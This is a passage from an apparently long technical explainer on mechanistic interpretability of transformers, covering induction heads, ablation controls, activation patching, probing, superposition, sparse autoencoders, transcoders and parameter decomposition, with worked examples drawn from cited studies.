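where e is a token's embedding and the primes mark the matrices of the previous-token head. The match is between token i and token j − 1, but the head copies from position j. If the matching position scores 8 and nine others score 0, the match gets a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 9), or 99.7 per cent.

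A single ordinary layer can't do this, because the key at B's position contains no information about the token before it. The induction rule is also more general than a stored word pair, since it works for any A and B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where word-pair statistics are no help. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's logit.

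Real induction heads can be more complicated than the four steps. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of connections between heads, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attended to the last several tokens. Models that store position embeddings in the stream can also form induction heads by using the positions themselves.

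### Ablation

Reading the weights gives a hypothesis about what a head does. Ablation tests whether the model relies on that head by replacing the head's output and measuring how the predictions change, and the result depends on what replaces the output.

| Method | The head's output becomes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Later layers may never have seen zeros there |
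| Mean ablation | Its average over many texts | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resampled ablation | Its value on another, randomly chosen text | It adds information from the wrong text |

Suppose a head's output along some direction is always 4 or 6, equally often. Zero ablation removes the constant part, 5, as well as the variation, and any damage to the model may come entirely from the missing constant. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only the information that distinguishes one text from another. But if the output is −3 or 3, the mean of 0 is an unusual input for later layers. Resampling always gives one of the usual values, but half the time that value is wrong for the text.

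Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their smaller models, removing one attention head at a time. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. In small models without MLPs, almost all of this gain came from induction heads. The evidence is weaker for models with MLPs, where the gain could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers.

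Removing heads one at a time can underestimate a circuit's effect if several heads do the same job. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives an example from a 51-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. Some training texts contained a secret code word and a later request for it. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code word's earlier position. Xu zero-ablated these four heads separately and together.

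| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy on code words | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads one at a time lowers accuracy by amounts that add up to 0.37, but removing them together lowers it by 0.69, so when one head is missing, the others make up for part of the loss. The four control heads matter almost as much as these four for ordinary text but not at all for code words, so the circuit is specific to the task.

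### Checking an ablation against random heads

A control like this tests whether removing any four heads would have done the same damage. It usually uses a single random choice of heads, and removing those can also do damage. In a 124-million-parameter model of GPT-2's design, removing six selected heads lowered induction accuracy from 16.1 to 0.85 per cent. Removing a random set from the same layers lowered it to 10.6 per cent, a drop more than a third as large.

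Xu then tested how much such controls vary, using three models with about 1 billion active parameters. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens containing the pattern A B … A. For each model, Xu repeated the control ablation with eight new random choices of heads, removing the same number from each layer as in the original.

| Model | Accuracy with no heads removed | Original control | Eight new controls: mean | Eight new controls: range |
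|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads made the model almost nine times as accurate, while removing another cut its accuracy by 84 per cent. Random variation in the test sequences can't explain this, since with 2,000 sequences it would shift these figures by only about a percentage point. Xu removed some of the suspected heads separately and found no consistent cause.

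Xu recommends at least five random choices when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. That is too lenient, because a second choice might give a very different result. Under this advice, a researcher who happened to draw a harmless set in Pythia 1B would have had no reason to try another.

A simple ranking test gives a better idea of how many controls are needed. If the selected heads are no different from random ones, the chance that removing them does more damage than all k controls is

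P = 1 / (k + 1)

Removing the 11 selected heads in Pythia 1B lowered accuracy to zero, below all nine controls, so P is 0.10. With five controls, P cannot fall below 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Running that many is practical because each control only requires running the finished model again, whereas testing another seed requires training another model. An ablation study should report the whole spread of its controls and match them to the circuit by layer and number of heads. It also helps to use a task the model does well, because a baseline of 4 per cent leaves little accuracy to lose.

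### Activation patching

Ablation shows that a head matters, but not which information it carries. Activation patching tests this with two prompts that differ in one respect. The usual clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, whose answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

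The usual measure is the logit difference:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

The second form holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator. The share of the clean result that the patch restores is

R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the model gives these logits:

| Run | Mary | John | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
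| Corrupted prompt | 11.6 | 14.9 | −3.3 |
| Corrupted prompt, one head's output from the clean run | 13.3 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

On the clean prompt, "Mary" is e^3.5 ≈ 33 times as likely as "John". The patch restores (0.1 + 3.3) / (3.5 + 3.3) = 50 per cent of the difference. Both prompts mention the same people and the same store, so the information the head carries must depend on which name comes second.

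Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give a different result. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right name, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the name. If both are necessary, corrupting one breaks the behaviour and restoring one doesn't help. Running both tests distinguishes the two cases.

The choice of measure matters too. Xu reports that one group of heads in OLMoE 1B-7B changed the logit difference on this task without changing how often the model's top answer was right.

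Testing every connection separately would take tens of thousands of runs even in GPT-2 small. Automated methods save time by estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient:

ΔLD ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a

where a is the activation. The estimate can be poor when the model responds nonlinearly to a, so refined versions average the gradient over several points between the two runs. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used such a method on models with 7 billion parameters and kept the 1,000 connections with the highest scores. They warn that this is a summary of the strongest connections and not a complete circuit. A cut-off of 1,000 always returns 1,000 connections, whether the behaviour needs fifty or five thousand.

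### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known circuit study of a small language model, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and others. The task, indirect object identification, is to name the person who receives the drink. The researchers worked backwards from the output and traced this behaviour to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

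The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition by the two-layer route described above. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then carry this information to the final position. There the information changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

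Two other groups of heads complicate this account. Negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Backup name movers have little effect until the main name movers are ablated, and then make up for much of the lost effect. Removing the heads that seem to produce the answer therefore reduces performance surprisingly little.

When the researchers mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept about 87 per cent of its average logit difference. They left the MLPs in place, so the result describes how heads move names around but not everything the model does to those names. It also covers only sentences built from a few templates.

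*Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and others, later found that the main negative head has a more general function. When earlier layers already predict a word that appears in the context, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. It does this on all kinds of text. This also explains part of the backup effect, because ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative head subtracts less from it.

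Other models may solve the task differently. Xu reports that the attention patterns most important for the task differ between model families at about 1 billion parameters, though the full analysis is in a companion paper that was still in preparation. The circuit is thus a good description of one model on one kind of sentence, and even there its measured quality depends partly on the method used to ablate the rest of the model.

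### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. It usually has the form

p(property | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is an activation vector, and w and b are the probe's own learned weights. The language model's weights stay fixed. In a well-known example, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used a related method to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from BERT, a transformer that sees the words on both sides of each position.

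If a probe works on text it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not use that information. Testing on new text is essential because a linear probe on 768 numbers can fit any labels for up to 769 examples, as long as the vectors are in general position.

A probe can succeed on new text even when the network has learned nothing. An untrained transformer gives each token its own random vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to verbs. Untrained attention heads also mix in vectors from earlier positions, which gives the probe some information about the context. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* shows that random layers can be useful, since its models learned modular addition with some layers frozen at their random initial values.

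One control is to train the same kind of probe on the same architecture with random weights. Suppose a probe is right 92 per cent of the time on the trained model and 85 per cent on the random one, while always guessing the most common answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Training the model then accounts for only 7 of the 32 percentage points by which the probe beats guessing. Using several random networks is better than using one, because the probe's accuracy varies between them. A second control trains the probe on arbitrary labels, one for each word, to measure how much it can memorize.

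To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. One way is to remove the probe's direction from the activation,

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

and check whether the predictions change as expected. Even then, w may overlap with directions the model uses for something else. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing either, because the model may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

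### When induction heads appear

With checkpoints, researchers can repeat these measurements throughout training. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 transformers and found that in models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the loss curve had a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The Pythia models trained from different seeds begin to grow more alike again at about step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, which is in the same window.

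The models' predictions changed as one would expect if they had learned to repeat earlier text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. The models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. They mixed each key with the key before it:

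kⱼ ← s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at B's position now contains information about A without any help from an earlier layer, much as a Canon layer would provide. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Together with the ablations, this makes a strong case for small models. For the largest models Olsson and colleagues had no ablations, and as few as 15 checkpoints each.

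None of this explains why the change is so sudden. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, note that researchers knew little about how induction heads emerge or how much they vary. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* offers one possible reason for the delay. It studies transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities that the model has to work out from the sequence itself. If B has followed A seven times out of ten, for example, the model should predict B after A with a probability of about 70 per cent. The models started by giving every token equal probability, then used the overall frequency of each token in the sequence, and only later switched, quite suddenly, to counting what followed the current token. The experiments suggest that the simpler solution delays the better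 one, perhaps because a model that already predicts fairly well from overall frequencies has less to gain from the first steps towards an induction head.

Xu follows heads through training without specifying a task. For each head, Xu collects the outputs on many examples in a matrix, computes its singular values σᵢ, and counts the directions in use:

PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

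PR is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 4 if they spread evenly over four. In the 51-million-parameter model, the PR of the four code-word heads rose from about 2 at step 400 to more than 20 by about step 900, as the heads began to attend to a different place in each example. A high PR shows only that a head's output varies with the text, so finding out what the head does takes other tests.

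### Susceptibilities

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) analyze all the attention heads and many kinds of text at once. Their model has 3 million parameters, two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code.

The method makes many small random changes to the weights near their trained values w*. It then checks which tokens become harder to predict when changes to a given head hurt the model overall. For a head C and a token y after context x, the susceptibility is

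χ = −Cov[ φ_C, ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ]

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only the head's weights change, ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token, and L is the overall loss. Changes that raise the overall loss are less likely to be sampled. Their probability is proportional to e^(−30 L(w)), multiplied by a term that keeps the weights near w*. Ignoring that term, a change that raises the loss by 0.1 is 5 per cent as likely as one that leaves it unchanged.

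Suppose two changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.01 and 0.03, and raise the loss on one token by 0.3 and 0.7 more than they raise the overall loss. The covariance is 0.002, so χ is −0.002. A negative value means damage to the head goes with a worse prediction of this token, so the head probably helps to predict it. Wang and colleagues call this expression. A positive value means the head probably makes the token less likely, which they call suppression.

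So each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues computed these lists for 260,000 tokens and mapped them with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar lists close together in two or three dimensions. The map is long and thin because 95 per cent of the variation lies along one direction, from tokens that nearly all heads express to tokens that nearly all heads suppress.

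The direction that explains the next most variation, 2.6 per cent, separates induction patterns from other tokens. It is barely visible in the map at step 9,000 but clear by step 17,500. Earlier studies of the same model found that its induction heads began to work over roughly this period, although the connections from previous-token heads had been growing since about step 2,000. The circuit therefore began to form thousands of steps before the behaviour changed much.

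Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with four seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the data order. The head labels below give the layer, counting from 0, and then the head's number within that layer.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in the same layer leaves the model unchanged. The number of heads used for the job does matter, and two of the runs used twice as many as the others. The four maps still looked very similar, with the same kinds of token in the same places.

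Differences in layer matter more. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, the heads that stood out for finding the code word were in the first layer under one seed and in the last three layers under the other five. Xu's results conflict on how separate these circuits are. According to a figure caption, removing the heads found under one seed has no effect on a model trained with another, but a table shows that removing the first-layer heads from one of the other models cut its accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251.

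The susceptibility map also showed a separate fin that nobody had been looking for. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, with longer runs farther out. The model apparently counts spaces, perhaps because its training text includes computer code, where indentation matters. The fin appeared in all four seeds, although it developed differently in some. UMAP can create false clusters, so Wang and colleagues varied its settings and ignored any pattern that didn't persist. They don't yet know how the heads count spaces, and a tokenizer that merged runs of spaces might make the fin disappear.

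## Splitting activations and weights into simpler parts

The indirect-object circuit consists only of attention heads. Transformers also contain MLP neurons, but many of them have no single role. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers have therefore looked for simpler parts in the activations or the weights.

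### Storing more features than dimensions

A vector of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in a network small enough to analyse by hand. It squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then tries to restore the list:

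h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, b is a learned bias, and column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction for feature i. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on S, the probability that a feature was inactive. When the features were always active, the model represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With S at 80 per cent, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

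Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose the directions have length 1, the bias is zero, and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The five outputs before the ReLU are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0 but leaves two false signals of 0.31. The model can remove these too by making the directions slightly longer and the bias negative. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. These settings also shrink weaker values, so an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.28, and any input below 0.31 gives 0.

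This arrangement fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. The sum of their directions points the same way as feature 2, so the model outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two that are present. If each feature is active 10 per cent of the time, two or more are active in only 8 per cent of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens in 81 per cent of inputs, which makes the pentagon useless.

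The ReLU is essential too. For a version of the model without it, Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference between them. With five equally important features and directions of length 1, keeping only two features gives a loss of 3, while the pentagon gives 7.5. With the ReLU and one feature active at a time, negative overlaps add no loss, and the pentagon's loss falls to 0.95.

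A real model has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. The amount of superposition may also depend on training settings. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition in toy models with 1,000 features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

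Superposition also isn't the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty in A but has three equally likely options in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, there are always two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that forcing few neurons to be active at once (a different approach from training with sparse weights) would not give clean neurons, so they analysed ordinary models after training instead.

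### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The encoder, in the first line, computes how active each entry is. The decoder, in the second, adds up the entries' directions dᵢ, which have length 1. The training loss is

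‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x and the second penalizes activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries and a less accurate copy. For a single entry with true strength a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder copies a strength of 1 as 0.9 and sets any strength below 0.1 to 0. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active entries, but it keeps the same number for every token, even if one token could be copied well with five and another would take fifty.

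The penalty can also be lower for the wrong dictionary. If two perpendicular features are both present at strength 1, representing them with separate entries gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. A large dictionary can include many such combined entries, even if the model treats the two features separately.

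### The one-layer study of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model. They looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 entries and set aside the 460 that were never or almost never active.

One of the remaining entries responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this entry is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron is equivalent to the entry, and the one that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the entry made Arabic text harder to predict. When the researchers held entries at a high value, the model generated text that fitted the interpretations of those entries.

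They chose that example because it was easy to check. For a broader test, one of them scored 162 dictionary entries and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant the item was quite interpretable. They also asked the language model Claude to predict which tokens an entry or neuron makes more likely, based on a written explanation of it. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for entries and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

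It is harder to say how much of the MLP the dictionary explains. Replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's copy raised the loss by 21 per cent as much as deleting the MLP's contribution did, so by this measure the dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the MLP's effect on the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 entries recovered 94.5 per cent. These percentages can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute late in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy raised the loss to a level GPT-4 had reached after 10 per cent of its training compute.

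The dictionary has no obvious right size either. With 512 entries, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 entries, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that a small dictionary summarizes a larger set of true features, but splitting could equally reflect the bias towards combinations described above. Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can also learn different entries. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that they had found interpretable features in an eight-layer model, but they still had no clear evidence that these were the true features or that they had found them all.

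### Autoencoders on untrained models

If an autoencoder finds what a model has learned, it should find much less in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of the trained models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread. In one set of copies, they kept the trained embeddings. As another control, they gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

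To score an autoencoder, they sampled 100 of its entries. A language model wrote an explanation of each entry based on texts that activated it. The same model was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. In many settings, random transformers scored close to trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between random and trained transformers was wider in the smallest models, where the random ones scored relatively low. Measures of how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations were also often similar for random and trained transformers.

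The type of entry explains much of this. Like a probe, an autoencoder can exploit the fixed random vectors of an untrained transformer, for example by learning an entry that responds only to the word "nature". An explanation for such an entry is easy to write and easy to check, but it describes the input, not anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each entry over tokens:

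H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the entry's total activity. H is 0 for an entry that responds to one token and 3.0 for one that responds equally to twenty. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise.

They considered two explanations for the sparse structure in random networks. The first is that the text itself has this structure and random layers preserve it: if x = Dz for some sparse vector z, then Wx = (WD)z, which uses the same z. The second is that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser. In toy experiments, they found some support for both explanations, but they left open which matters more.

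This result undermines the use of a high average interpretability score as evidence that an autoencoder has found learned computation. Heap and colleagues note that it doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model. The autoencoder again found many single-token entries, along with others that they couldn't interpret. The two groups found similar things in random networks but drew different conclusions, partly because a scoring program gives simple entries the top score.

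Measuring how entries affect the model's output gives a stronger reply. The autoencoder isn't trained on how later parts of the model use an activation, so it can't fit its entries to those effects. If removing an entry for Arabic script makes Arabic text harder to predict, the trained model must be using that entry's direction. But this evidence covers only the entries that someone has tested. An autoencoder study should therefore test the effects of randomly chosen entries as well as the best ones. It should also report scores for a copy of the model with random weights, which takes little compute for small models.

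### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the MLP produced them. Each dictionary direction usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing an entry back through an MLP means following all of them. Transcoders avoid this by imitating the MLP. They take the MLP's input x, compute a few active entries zᵢ, and use these to predict the MLP's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of cell biology, gives the training loss as

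‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

A transcoder is thus a wider MLP with few active neurons, and a researcher can use it in place of the original when tracing circuits. The direct effect of entry i in one layer on entry j in a later layer is then

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that entry i writes and eⱼ is the direction that entry j reads. The product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the weights, and zᵢ depends on the text. If the product is 0.4 and entry i has an activity of 2, it adds 0.8 to the input of entry j. On a text where entry i is inactive, it adds nothing, but the connection of 0.4 is still there.

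Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability to humans. The researchers also used them to study how GPT-2 small completes a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first. Earlier circuit work had struggled to trace such behaviour through the MLPs.

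Superposition makes the fixed connections hard to read. When directions overlap, dᵢ · eⱼ can be well above zero for two unrelated entries, like the 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights. They do little harm on a single text, because most entries are inactive. But someone reading the weights to learn what the model does on all texts has to deal with all of them at once. For this reason, Olah and colleagues trace circuits on one example at a time, and they see interference weights as a central obstacle to going beyond single examples.

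A transcoder can also match the MLP's output while computing it differently. Braun and colleagues object that the transcoder's entries don't correspond to particular weights in the original model. This makes it hard to use a transcoder to edit the model or predict its behavior on unfamiliar text.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights into parts instead of imitating the model. The parts have to add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

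A small matrix shows why the choice of parts matters. Take

W = [2 0; 0 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows, and suppose that every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). One way to split W is into [2 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 3]. The input (1, 0) needs only the first part, and (0, 1) needs only the second. Another way is into [1 1; 1.5 1.5] and [1 −1; −1.5 1.5]. These also add up to W, but now both inputs need both parts. The first split is better because it matches how the inputs use the matrix.

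*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It looks for parts that give the shortest description of what the network does on each input. Each part has as many parameters as the whole network, so splitting a 28-million-parameter network into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers. The experimenter also has to choose in advance how many parts an input may use. The method uses gradients to estimate which parts matter most, and such estimates are often poor.

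Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and less sensitive to settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes its result along another, u_c. A piece of a 768-by-768 matrix can therefore be stored as 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

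A small extra network predicts the importance g_c(x) of each piece for each input, between 0 and 1. To test the predictions, the method multiplies every piece by a random number

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is uniform between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is. A piece with an importance of 0 may keep any share of its strength. Apart from an extra term that masks one layer at a time, the training loss is

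mean (W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ)² + β₁ D + β₂ Σ_c g_cᵖ

where D is the difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks, and p is a positive constant. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, and D pushes back whenever the network really needs a piece.

Removing all the pieces judged unimportant at once would be a weaker test than using random masks to remove part of each. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. Random masks might keep 90 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second, which would shift the output by 3.5 and show that the pieces matter.

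### Toy models with known answers

To check whether a decomposition is right, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they already know, such as the toy model of superposition. When this model represents five features in two dimensions, its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, and the correct decomposition has five pieces, one for each column. Ordinary matrix methods would split W into only two pieces because it has rank 2. SPD can find all five because it allows more pieces than W has rows or columns.

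Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on five such networks. Three came from the work on APD, which had found their known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. The other two were new: a superposition model with an extra matrix in the middle, and a deeper version of a network that spreads its representations over several layers. They report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all five, including the two new networks, which were too difficult for APD.

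These results are good evidence that SPD can find single pieces, at least when a clear answer exists. They are weaker evidence about larger mechanisms, because SPD finds only pieces that lie within one matrix. If a mechanism extends over several layers, someone has to group its pieces afterwards. In these tests the researchers already knew the right groups, which nobody will know in a language model.

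### Decomposing a small language model

Braun and colleagues scaled the approach up to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. Their version, VPD, adds an adversary to the random masks. At each training step, the adversary uses gradients to search for the masks that do the most damage while sparing the important pieces.

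The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 for each token. Those 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, so the full set isn't necessarily smaller than the 28 million parameters it describes. The advantage is that a researcher has to consider only about 2 per cent of the pieces at a time.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute at which the original model had this loss |
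|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces marked as important therefore reproduce an earlier, weaker version of the model. They are also not robust to an adversarial search for harmful masks. After 20 steps of the search, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps it was 25 nats. Guessing uniformly would give at most 10.8 nats with this vocabulary. The model thus still depends on many pieces marked as unimportant, at least in unusual combinations, though Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

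The researchers compared VPD with transcoders on the same model. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD gave a smaller rise in loss for the same number of active parts. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the final output, while transcoders learn to copy each layer. With matched objectives, VPD no longer consistently beat the transcoders, although its results depended less on the choice of objective. The two methods were about equally interpretable once the researchers ignored parts with an importance below 0.1.

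VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. Larger transcoder dictionaries used more entries, but further tests showed that the extra entries were mostly splits of existing ones. VPD used no more pieces when the number available was raised from half the standard number to four times it. The masks probably explain this. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the copies marked as unimportant would still be partly switched on and would spoil the output.

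The method also applies to attention, where it suggests that single heads are sometimes the wrong unit. If one piece of the query matrix reads along v_q and one piece of the key matrix reads along v_k, their contribution to the attention score in head h is

(v_q·xᵢ) (u_qʰ·u_kʰ) (v_k·xⱼ)

leaving out the scaling and the rotary position encoding. The middle factor shows how strongly the pair acts in each head. In the second layer, one query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece responds to "it". Together they make the verb attend to an earlier "it", mostly in one head but also in another. The detector is crude, since it sometimes picks out an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. Deleting either head would remove part of this behaviour along with whatever else the head does.

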